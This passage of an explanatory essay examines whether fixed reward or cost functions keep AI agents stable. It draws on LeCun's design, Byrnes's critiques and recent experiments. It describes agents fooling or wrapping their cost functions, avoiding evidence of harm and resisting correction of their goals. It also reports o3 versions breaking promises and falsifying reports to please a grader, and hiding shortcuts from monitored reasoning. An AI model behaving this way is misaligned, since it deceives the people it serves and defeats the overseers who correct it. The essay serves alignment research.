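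If the encoder's output for a given burn falls by 10% a month, it takes just over 13 months to fall from 0.8 to 0.2. An engineer who recalibrates the cost function every three months limits the error to 27%, compared with 72% for yearly recalibration. The commenter would go further and hold the higher levels of the world model almost constant for five years at a time, so that the public could get used to them. That would give up much of the lifelong learning that LeCun's design is meant to provide.

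### Changing the weights or avoiding the evidence

The robot can reach a cost of 0.6 even if its encoder still outputs 0.8, because the configurator can lower the weight on damage from 3 to 0.75 (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). The configurator has to learn which settings suit which task. If its training rewards finishing tasks quickly, it may learn that a low weight on damage usually helps, and keep it low. The cost module's code would be intact, but for practical purposes this would be a mapping change.

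Meditators' relief from pain mostly ends with the session, and LeCun's robot would need something that made its own reduction temporary too.

An agent might also avoid learning things that would raise its cost. Whether this benefits the agent depends on the shape of the cost function. Suppose a care robot's cost is three times the distress it perceives in a patient. It hears a thud from the next room and estimates an even chance that the patient has fallen, with a distress of 0.8, or is fine, with a distress of 0. If it looks, its expected cost is half of 2.4, or 1.2. If it stays where it is and its world model puts the distress at the average of 0.4, its cost is also 1.2, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

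Now suppose the designer makes the cost function ignore any distress below 0.5, so that the robot doesn't react to every sigh. Looking still has an expected cost of 1.2, but staying out of the room has a cost of 0, so the robot does best to remain uncertain. A cost function that responded only to what the camera showed would create the same incentive.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay concludes from examples like this that physical immutability is not enough, and that LeCun's agent would be as prone as people are to manipulating its own values. The commenter suggests that an agent with access to its own hardware could wrap the cost module in another module that alters its output. It could arrange not to receive reports of harm it had caused, as leaders who order atrocities have done. It could also learn to regulate the internal states that the cost module reads, or alter the memories that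 give a situation its meaning.

The human studies give good evidence that people can learn to change their internal descriptions and states, but not that they can alter the reward signal after the reward function has produced it. Wrapping the module would be much easier for a program that can edit its own files than for a person.

### Inputs that fool a frozen cost function

Byrnes's main argument does not require anything to drift. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include social drives, such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain, but he does not say how to compute them, so Byrnes imagines one way. Engineers collect video from a robot's cameras and ask people to score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is happy or in pain. They combine the scores, train a network to predict the combined score from any frame, freeze the network and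 install it in the cost module.

The network learned from ordinary scenes, but the robot will later choose what to look at. In Byrnes's example, the robot likes watching films of happy people and starts making its own. While trying out the editing software, it discovers that certain textures, which mean nothing to a person, give the film an extremely good score because of an error in the network. The network is frozen, so the error remains and the robot can use it again.

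Byrnes calls this problem adversarial because the agent's search for better scores leads it towards the network's mistakes. The network has to classify images that a capable planner has chosen for their effect on the score, out of everything the planner could create, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to handle whatever images happen to come up.

The same agent might also get a good score by drugging people until they praise it continually. The network could correctly detect that the people are smiling and thanking the robot, and the mistake would be having chosen those signs as the goal. Byrnes offers both scenes as examples of possible failures, not as predictions. They show that a cost function can fail because the network misclassifies a situation, or because it classifies the situation correctly but the function rewards the wrong thing.

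The network might be harder to fool if it read the learned description instead of raw pixels, as Byrnes accepts, but the labels would be harder to supply. If a patient is physically comfortable but frightened, Byrnes would want the cost to be low when the agent is considering the comfort and high when it is considering the fear. The people supplying the labels would then have to know which aspect the agent's internal description represents, and nobody can yet read such descriptions reliably.

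The critic has a similar weakness. It learns from the costs of past situations but must estimate the costs of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, each with a true future cost of 1, and the critic's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the lowest estimate will be about −0.6. With only ten plans, it would average about 0.2, so a wider search lowers the chosen plan's estimated cost but not its true cost.

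A critic's mistake changes behaviour but not the reward signal, as when Balleine's sated rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer needed. They stopped after a few trials in which they received the food. An agent would not have repeated trials in which to correct its mistake if its plan involved an irreversible action.

Even an accurate cost function with a perfect critic could cause problems. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to prevent people from refusing to recharge it, by persuading them or by taking control of the power supply. Byrnes makes the same argument about avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity. Removing those drives is not an easy solution. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a wish to design better solar cells would also give it a reason to acquire resources. Treating the agent kindly does not ensure that it will be kind in return, unless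 its design makes it care about people.

Byrnes believes that suitable social drives exist, since most people have them, and guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. But nobody knows what those lines are, and making the cost function immutable before anyone does would preserve any mistakes in it.

### What freezing does prevent

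LeCun's rule still prevents the most direct form of drift. Let the robot's cost be C = wd, where d is perceived damage and w starts at 3, and suppose that training could adjust w to lower the cost. With d at 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.5, each step would reduce w by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The weight would fall to 2.6, then 2.2, and after eight steps it would be −0.2, so the robot would prefer to be damaged. Freezing w prevents this no matter how long the robot trains or how good it becomes at reducing its cost.

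A frozen function also makes faults elsewhere in the agent easier to fix. If an engineer discovers the encoder's error in June and restores the January version, the burn goes back to a cost of 2.4. If the weight had changed too, the engineer would have to work out its old value and why it changed. Faults are also easier to locate, because an unexpected cost must come from the input or the configurator's settings.

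LeCun's agent might not choose to corrupt its own encoder. Suppose it considers retraining the encoder so that burns come out as 0.2. If the planner predicts what will happen to the hand and describes the result with the present encoder, the burn still has a cost of 2.4, so retraining brings no benefit. If it predicts the retrained encoder's output instead, the cost is 0.6 and retraining looks worthwhile. LeCun's cost module scores states predicted by the world model, which is compatible with either method, so a designer could choose the first for safety. That would not prevent unplanned drift in the encoder.

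LeCun has continued to defend hard-wired objectives. In a LinkedIn post written while he was still at Meta and quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he proposed building AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considered submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails, and would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compared the guardrails to instincts and drives in animals.

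Several simple guardrails are probably safer than one general measure of human happiness, because each is easier to test and a plan that exploits an error in one may still violate another. But they all depend on perception. A rule against running people over won't protect a pedestrian the encoder fails to represent, and a rule of submission requires the agent to recognise who is giving an instruction and what they mean.

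LeCun sees recent accidents as engineering failures. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he discussed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He blamed the badly designed sandboxes, the restricted environments that should have contained the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". Better sandboxes would help, since they limit an agent's actions whatever its cost function is. But if the agents were following their objective, the case also shows how an unchanged objective can lead to harm.

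### How much of LeCun's module exists

By late 2026 LeCun's programme had produced working world models and planners, but he and his collaborators do not appear to have published a detailed intrinsic cost module. His new company, AMI Labs, describes its goal as systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". Its public description does not specify what the guardrails compute or how they would stay accurate while the world model learns. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes the company as secretive about its technical progress, so it may have built more than it has disclosed.

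Published planning systems mostly use a simpler cost function. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder compresses each observation into a description, and a second network predicts how that description will change. To plan, the agent searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the description of a goal. *VJEPA* (2026) reviews several such systems. Their cost functions measure progress on a task and have no terms for pain, hunger or the welfare of people nearby.

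One of these systems deliberately lets learning determine the cost. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, trained the encoder so that the distance between its descriptions of two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. Two points on opposite sides of a wall might look alike to a camera, but their descriptions should be far apart. The method planned much better than standard JEPA models on simple control tasks. The distance formula can stay fixed while the encoder learns which states count as close. This is useful when the cost is meant to guide a task, but it would be hazardous if the cost were meant to protect people.

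The hard-wired controller that Dupoux and colleagues propose is closer to an intrinsic cost module, since it could supply the learning systems with internal rewards. They call it a blueprint that needs substantial further work, and they do not fully specify its signals and circuits. They also suggest that an outer training process, modelled on evolution, could design the controller before each agent's life begins. The controller would then be fixed during each agent's life but learned over generations, which supports the commenter's view that immutability depends on the timescale.

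### Models that learn to please their grader

Reinforcement learning in language models is a related case. A program called a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is outside the model, so the model cannot edit it by learning, but training can change how the model gets its score and what it aims for.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Much as the cook might stop complaining about burns that still hurt, the model changed its reports without improving its behaviour.

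*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what the grader rewards when they believe that users or developers want something else. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, so the researchers had to give the model a reason to choose between helping users and scoring highly.

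The researchers did this by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If the first copy then used more single quotation marks than the second, it was following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

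The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more strongly. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so a general increase in obedience to any authority would not explain the result.

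The most worrying test involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the early version believed that the grader wanted the task finished, its odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled. For the late version, the odds rose by a factor of about 68. In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted, so the late version usually followed the grader's wishes over its developers'. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

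The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests but smaller and uncertain on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better or recalled them more often, but the researchers tested these and other explanations and none accounted for the change. The results describe versions of o3 without safety training, and that training might have made the released model behave differently.

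Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning encourages this tendency because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures that may help researchers test this.

These experiments found drift in what the model learned to pursue, but they do not show a reward function changing. LeCun's agent would use its cost function whenever it plans, whereas a deployed language model can run without a grader. This gives LeCun's agent a more definite objective, but because it is designed to follow its cost function, any gap between what that function scores well and what the designer wanted would directly affect its choices.

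### What an engineer can freeze and a brain cannot

The robot differs from a person here because an engineer can control how its encoder changes. The engineer can freeze the encoder along with the cost function, or use a frozen copy to supply the cost function's input while another copy continues to learn. The engineer can also store the sensor readings from January's burn and run them through every new version of the encoder. If the output falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the engineer can reject the update before the robot touches another pan.

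A person's sensory nerves, spinal cord and cortex adapt as they are used, and the person cannot stop that learning only in the pathways that carry pain. The brain also keeps no copy of its earlier encoder, so researchers have to use brain scans and tests of discrimination to infer whether the encoder's description of a burn has changed. The human evidence therefore shows how much the input to a fixed reward function can change in an agent that has to keep learning throughout, a limitation that an artificial agent need not share.

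A frozen encoder may not recognise an induction hob as hot if it stopped learning before the robot encountered one, and somebody will have to update it when the robot gets new sensors or moves to a different kitchen. Freezing the encoder also leaves several of the other routes open. The configurator can still turn down the weight on damage, the critic can still misjudge an unfamiliar plan, and the care robot can still stay out of the patient's room. The film made by Byrnes's robot fools its scoring network even though that network is frozen all the way from video frame to score.

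## Designs that keep, loosen or replace the fixed reward function

A frozen cost module is one way to give an agent stable drives. A designer could instead build an agent that chooses to protect its own reward function, tie the agent's rewards to its changing needs, let people revise the reward function while the agent is in use, or let the agent relieve its own distress. Each design holds something different constant, but one agent could combine several of them.

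| Design | What stays constant | What can change | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protecting reward | The present reward function, because the agent prefers to keep it | Predictions, skills and harmless parts of its own code | People who train themselves to like coffee seem to count against it, but may be serving goals they already had |
| Homeostatic reward | The set points and the rule that turns need into reward | The needs, and so the reward for each thing | Hunger and salt appetite support it |
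| Adjustable reward | The procedure for revising the reward | The reward function | Children who learn to like chilli give it weak support, because their reward function may not have changed |
| Self-regulated distress | The events that cause distress | How strong the distress is, how long it lasts, or how the agent relates to it | Meditation supports it, and people born unable to feel pain count against taking it too far |

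### Why a planner might leave its own goals alone

LeCun's agent would reject a plan to corrupt its encoder if it judged the result with its current encoder. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a similar result for goals. Their agents can rewrite their own utility function, the counterpart of a reward function, at any step. Whether they do depends on which version they use to score the future and whether they foresee how the rewrite will change their later actions.

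At present, the kitchen robot receives a penalty of 2.4 for grabbing the hot pan and 1 for leaving it on the stove, so it leaves it. If the robot could set its weight on damage to zero, it would grab the pan without penalty, but the heat would still damage its hand.

| Type of agent | Scores the future with | Expects that after the rewrite it will | Cost with the rewrite | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
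| Hedonistic | The new function | Grab the pan | 0 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present function | Leave the pan | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic | The present function | Grab the pan | 2.4 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its reward function, while the realistic agent keeps it. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its function and changing it, so it might change it by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning creates the hedonistic agent's incentive to rewrite its function, because the agent maximises whatever reward it will receive at each step.

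An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent would modify itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. Even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, the changes it makes to itself will leave its later choices as good as before by its original standards. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster.

The proof holds only if the agent starts out planning optimally and knows which of its actions would alter its goals. It wouldn't protect a Mars rover that doesn't realise a collision could damage its computer. The proof also doesn't cover the collapse that LeCun fears, which would come from training rather than from a plan, so the designer would still have to prevent training from changing the reward function.

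Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent could also tamper with its inputs. A chess-playing agent might alter the chess program so that the program reported wins, even though it would not redefine every position as a win. An agent given the wrong goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct that goal. An agent whose goal was supposed to improve as it learned about people's values would have a reason to stop learning, because it would judge its future goal by its present one.

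People sometimes set out to change what they enjoy. Someone who forces down coffee until it tastes good, in order to stay awake or fit in with colleagues, is judging the change by goals they already have. This is consistent with the proof about the realistic agent, which excludes only changes that make later behaviour worse by present standards. Jhana practitioners also seem to judge their future by more than how good it will feel, since they can produce intense pleasure and still end their sessions.

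### Values that change with need

An agent with a homeostatic reward function has no reason to keep pursuing more of one thing, and if it has several needs, it does worse by overindulging one. In the grid world of *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an agent that stayed at a rich source of one resource would meet its need for that resource while its other needs grew.

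Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, write that such an agent needs internal variables that follow their own dynamics, remain more stable than the outside world and supply its primary reward. The outside world should affect these variables only selectively, as the weather affects a person's body temperature through the skin.

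Beren Millidge makes a bolder claim in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, arguing that human hunger and happiness prove a controller can change an agent's values without ruining its behaviour. People's hunger rises and falls, and their happiness tends to drift back to a baseline after good or bad events (the hedonic treadmill). In the brain, the controller is mostly the hypothalamus, which is much simpler than the cortex it influences. Engineers might use similar controllers to correct a mistaken objective, or to stop an agent from acting when it is very unsure what its objective is.

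As Balleine's sated rats showed, values learned in hunger can be wrong after a meal, and an animal has no time to relearn them every time it eats. Millidge's solution is to learn a separate value function for each kind of reward and add them together according to present need:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Suppose going to the kitchen has a value of 8 for food and 1 for water, while going to the well has 0 for food and 6 for water. If both weights are 1, the kitchen totals 9 and the well 6, so the agent goes to the kitchen. If a meal cuts the weight on food to 0.2, the kitchen's total falls to 2.6 and the agent goes to the well, with no retraining. The sum is exact only for the behaviour on which the agent learned the separate values, so it can undervalue a plan that makes sense only under the new weights. Blending actions instead of values would be worse because, as one commenter on the essay points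 out, a driver who wants to turn both left and right should not steer between the two.

Millidge thinks the salt-deprived rats used some method like this, but the experiment cannot rule out that they imagined or predicted the taste.

A more basic objection is that Millidge's examples may not involve a change in the reward function. A commenter argues that a function with adjustable parameters is equivalent to a fixed function that takes those parameters as inputs. If so, hunger is a change in the animal's state, and it shows how flexibly an animal can behave with a fixed reward function. This reading supports the homeostatic design but not Millidge's description of it as a change of values.

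Adaptation to a promotion or a bereavement might be different if it permanently moved a person's baseline. Lee and colleagues mention robots whose artificial hormones can make them tolerate a larger energy deficit where energy is plentiful. This would be a state change if the tolerance shrank again when energy became scarce, but a mapping change if it were permanent.

Millidge admits that these controls sometimes fail. Someone with bulimia may eat to relieve hunger and then vomit, and severe depression seems to stop mood from returning to its baseline. Many people would probably remove the controls if that gave them pleasure that never faded, which is close to what Everitt's hedonistic agent does.

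### Satisfying a need without doing the task

The total reward from relieving needs is limited, so an agent should gain little by cheating. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this limit protects an agent in practice. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned reward by relieving needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Because any growth in a need reduced their reward, they could never earn more than 0.75 this way in one attempt. Reaching the goal quickly earned almost 1.

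Some agents also had a button that reset every need to zero. On the layouts that Metoyer checked afterwards, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal. A perfect planner would therefore have done the task with or without the button. The agents, however, learned by trial and error with a standard algorithm. They solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, they solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

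In two of the four main settings, the agents pressed the button less often than an agent choosing at random would have, so addiction to the button does not fully explain their failure. Their behaviour stayed close to random because they never learned the task. In one set of comparisons, agents with no needs, and so no internal reward, succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs succeeded in all 20 runs without a button but in only 1 with it.

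A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success to 20 of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 achieved only 3 of 20. Freezing the reward function would not have helped, because the button changed the needs that the function took as input. These are small, artificial worlds with one learning algorithm, but they show that a proof about the best plan may not predict what a learner will do. The same caution applies to the proof about realistic agents.

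Language models can also fail to hold a quantity near a target, even when they receive clear feedback. In *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini adjusted one or two numbers for 100 turns while random events pushed the numbers up or down. Each unit of consumption earned 1 point, but each turn at 11 units above the target lost 110 points, so overshooting could not improve the score. In many trials the models did well for tens of turns, then started repeating old actions or raising a number further and further. They struggled to wait for an excess to pass when they had two targets, though they could do so with one.

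Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026. The scores appeared only as text and were not used to train the models. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can follow a description of a need, not whether a homeostatic reward would control the model.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reports that agents helped a partner only when their own drive included the partner's distance from its set points. For example, an agent's drive could be the sum of both agents' squared deficits. If the agent has a deficit of 2, its partner has a deficit of 6, and one unit of food reduces either deficit by 1, then eating the food lowers the agent's drive by 4 − 1 = 3, while giving it away lowers the drive by 36 − 25 = 11.

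The agent must still perceive the partner's need, so it could stop helping if its encoder drifts. Delay could also be harmful if the agents are vulnerable as they are in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), where an agent in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself.

### Letting people revise the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user wanted to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how the agent combined them. If the agent pursued a goal to excess, people could express concern and the reward would change in response.

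A reward function that users can change would let them correct mistakes that a frozen one would preserve. Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that such corrections work only while people can see what is wrong and the agent cannot stop them from fixing it. A capable agent could learn to behave well only while the user is watching, or to keep the user from changing its reward.

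An agent can judge a future in which its reward has changed by its present reward or by whatever reward will apply at the time. Suppose a fitness agent's reward currently counts only walking, which earns it 8 points a day, and the user is thinking of switching it to sleep. After the switch the agent would earn 3 points a day for sleep, and the user would walk so little that the old reward would be only 2. The agent compares 8 with 2 if it uses its present reward and 8 with 3 if it uses the later one, so it tries to prevent the switch in both cases.

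If the reward currently counts sleep and the user is considering switching to walking, the first agent tries to keep the reward on sleep, and the second encourages the switch because walking would yield more reward, so neither leaves the decision to the user. Treating the user's setting as an input to a fixed reward function does not solve the problem, because the agent may then try to influence the setting.

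In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls for much more work on reward functions. A designer can say in plain English that an agent should care about people, but has to write the reward function as a working program. Byrnes complains that the people working hardest to build powerful reinforcement-learning agents have given this little thought, and wants to know which reward function, if any, would make an agent care about human welfare for its own sake.

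A companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function need not produce a ruthless agent. A commenter on Millidge's essay is less reassured, arguing that the large genetic component of sociopathy suggests ordinary kindness depends on a specific instinct, which an engineer copying human nature could miss.

Upbringing is the nearest human equivalent to an adjustable reward function, but the Mexican villagers who introduced their children to chilli could not edit the children's reward functions directly. An engineer who can do so has more control than any parent, but can learn little from parents about what such edits would do.

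### Relief from distress and the work that pain does

Another reason to loosen a fixed reward function is to spare the machine suffering. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, ask how engineers could build a conscious machine that does not suffer. They follow the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who defines suffering as a negative state that a system identifies with and cannot escape. They reject removing negative states, though it would end the suffering, because a machine has to prefer reaching its goals to missing them. They also cite simulations in which alternating between positive and negative states motivated agents better than positive states alone.

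Agarwal and Edelman propose keeping the machine's negative states but changing how it relates to them. Engineers might train it, partly through exercises like those of meditators, to identify with bare awareness instead of with a self to which bad things happen. Or they might widen its self-model. Many learning agents have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that evaluates them. If the machine identified with both, it could recognise the source of its distress and expect the distress to end as its performance improved. Agarwal and Edelman also suggest shutting down the self-model during routine work and restoring it for difficult or dangerous decisions.

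All of this is speculative, and nobody knows how to check whether a machine is suffering. Reports from experienced meditators offer some support for the proposal. But it requires the machine to keep learning from its mistakes as well as it did before, and the meditation studies did not test whether people learn less from pain when it bothers them less.

Letting an agent directly control the strength of its distress would be riskier. The child who touched a hot pan learned to avoid it from a reward of −10. An agent that could set its reward to 0 on contact would have a prediction error of 0 and learn nothing. Even making the agent wait briefly before changing the reward might not be enough. If the pain would have lasted five moments at −2 each and the agent ended it after the first, the agent would learn to expect a total of −2 instead of −10, and might accept the burn for a small benefit.

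People born unable to feel pain illustrate the danger. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), Cox and colleagues describe six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, though they could feel touch, warmth and cold. All of them had injured their lips or tongue by biting, and most had fractures or bone infections that went unnoticed at first. The researchers' attention was first drawn by a boy who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on hot coals. He died after jumping off a roof. Adults' warnings about injury do not seem to protect such children as well as pain would.

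These children lacked a working sodium channel that nerves need to transmit pain signals, so those signals never reached the reward function. That is a much greater loss than relief after an injury, because someone who takes a painkiller for a burn has already had a chance to learn from it. A designer could copy this order by training the critic on the full penalty for the injury and letting the agent reduce its distress afterwards. The designer could also penalize relief. Metoyer's penalty of 0.1 worked in a grid world, but in a more complicated setting a designer would not know how large to make it.

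### A relief button for language models

In *The Pain Axis* (released in September 2026 and substantially revised in October), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg gave language models a button that could end an artificially induced state resembling pain. They first compared the internal activity of 25 models on sentences about pain with their activity on sentences about fear, anger, harmless sensations and neutral events. The average difference was each model's "pain direction". Adding this direction to a model's activity while it completed neutral sentences made it write about being trapped, worthless or hurt.

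For the button test, they first trained three Qwen 2.5 models to stop replying that an AI has no feelings. They then steered each model by adding the pain direction and made it choose between two buttons. In some choices, one button was labelled as relieving the model's pain but also doing some harm, such as deleting photos of the user's children, and the other button was connected to nothing. Pressing the relief button ended the steering in one version and changed nothing in the sham version, but the model saw only the word "Done" in both. If a model pressed the button to get relief, it should stop once the steering ended and continue pressing in the sham version.

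The two larger models appeared to do this. In the costly choices, they pressed the same button again 24–72% of the time after real relief and 88–97% of the time after sham relief. But a random direction of equal strength produced nearly the same pattern. In the middle-sized model, with 32 billion parameters, the gap between sham and real relief was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with random ones. The repeated presses depended on whether the researchers were disturbing the model's activity, and it hardly mattered whether the disturbance was related to pain.

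The same model's first choices, made before any button had taken effect, also count against relief-seeking.

| First option, and the alternative | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve its pain, or do nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Relieve its pain and delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 15% | 55% |
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
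| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 88% |

The pain direction made the model less likely to take free relief, and a promise of relief made it less likely to delete the photos. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupted the model's usual avoidance of harm. It is not clear that the model preferred harm, because when they asked which button was better and, separately, which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both on 52% of prompts.

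They suggest a comparison with animals that stop trying to escape after shocks they could not avoid, but acknowledge that steering may simply have overloaded the model's decision-making. The effect appeared only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At one and a half times the usual strength, the model's choices depended on which button came first.

The lack of relief-seeking is not conclusive. In follow-up tests with unlabelled buttons, the earlier conversation still carried the effects of steering after a press, so the model may not have been able to detect any improvement. In a separate test, another model, OLMo-2, called an unexplained reset tool on 2–5% of turns when steered with the pain direction, compared with 7–9% for a random direction. In earlier runs, a direction for general negative feeling had produced calls on 21–35% of turns, so the result may depend on which negative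 state researchers induce.

The experiment could not show how an agent would treat its own reward function, because the models had not learned to reduce the pain direction as a cost, and their choices during a trial did not train them. LeCun's agent, which plans to lower its intrinsic cost, might use a relief button very differently. Testing such an agent would require a sham button and an equally strong disturbance unrelated to its cost, for the same reason that naloxone experiments need participants who have not learned any relief. The researchers would then have to remove the button, return the agent to the hot pan, and see whether it had learned to leave the pan alone.
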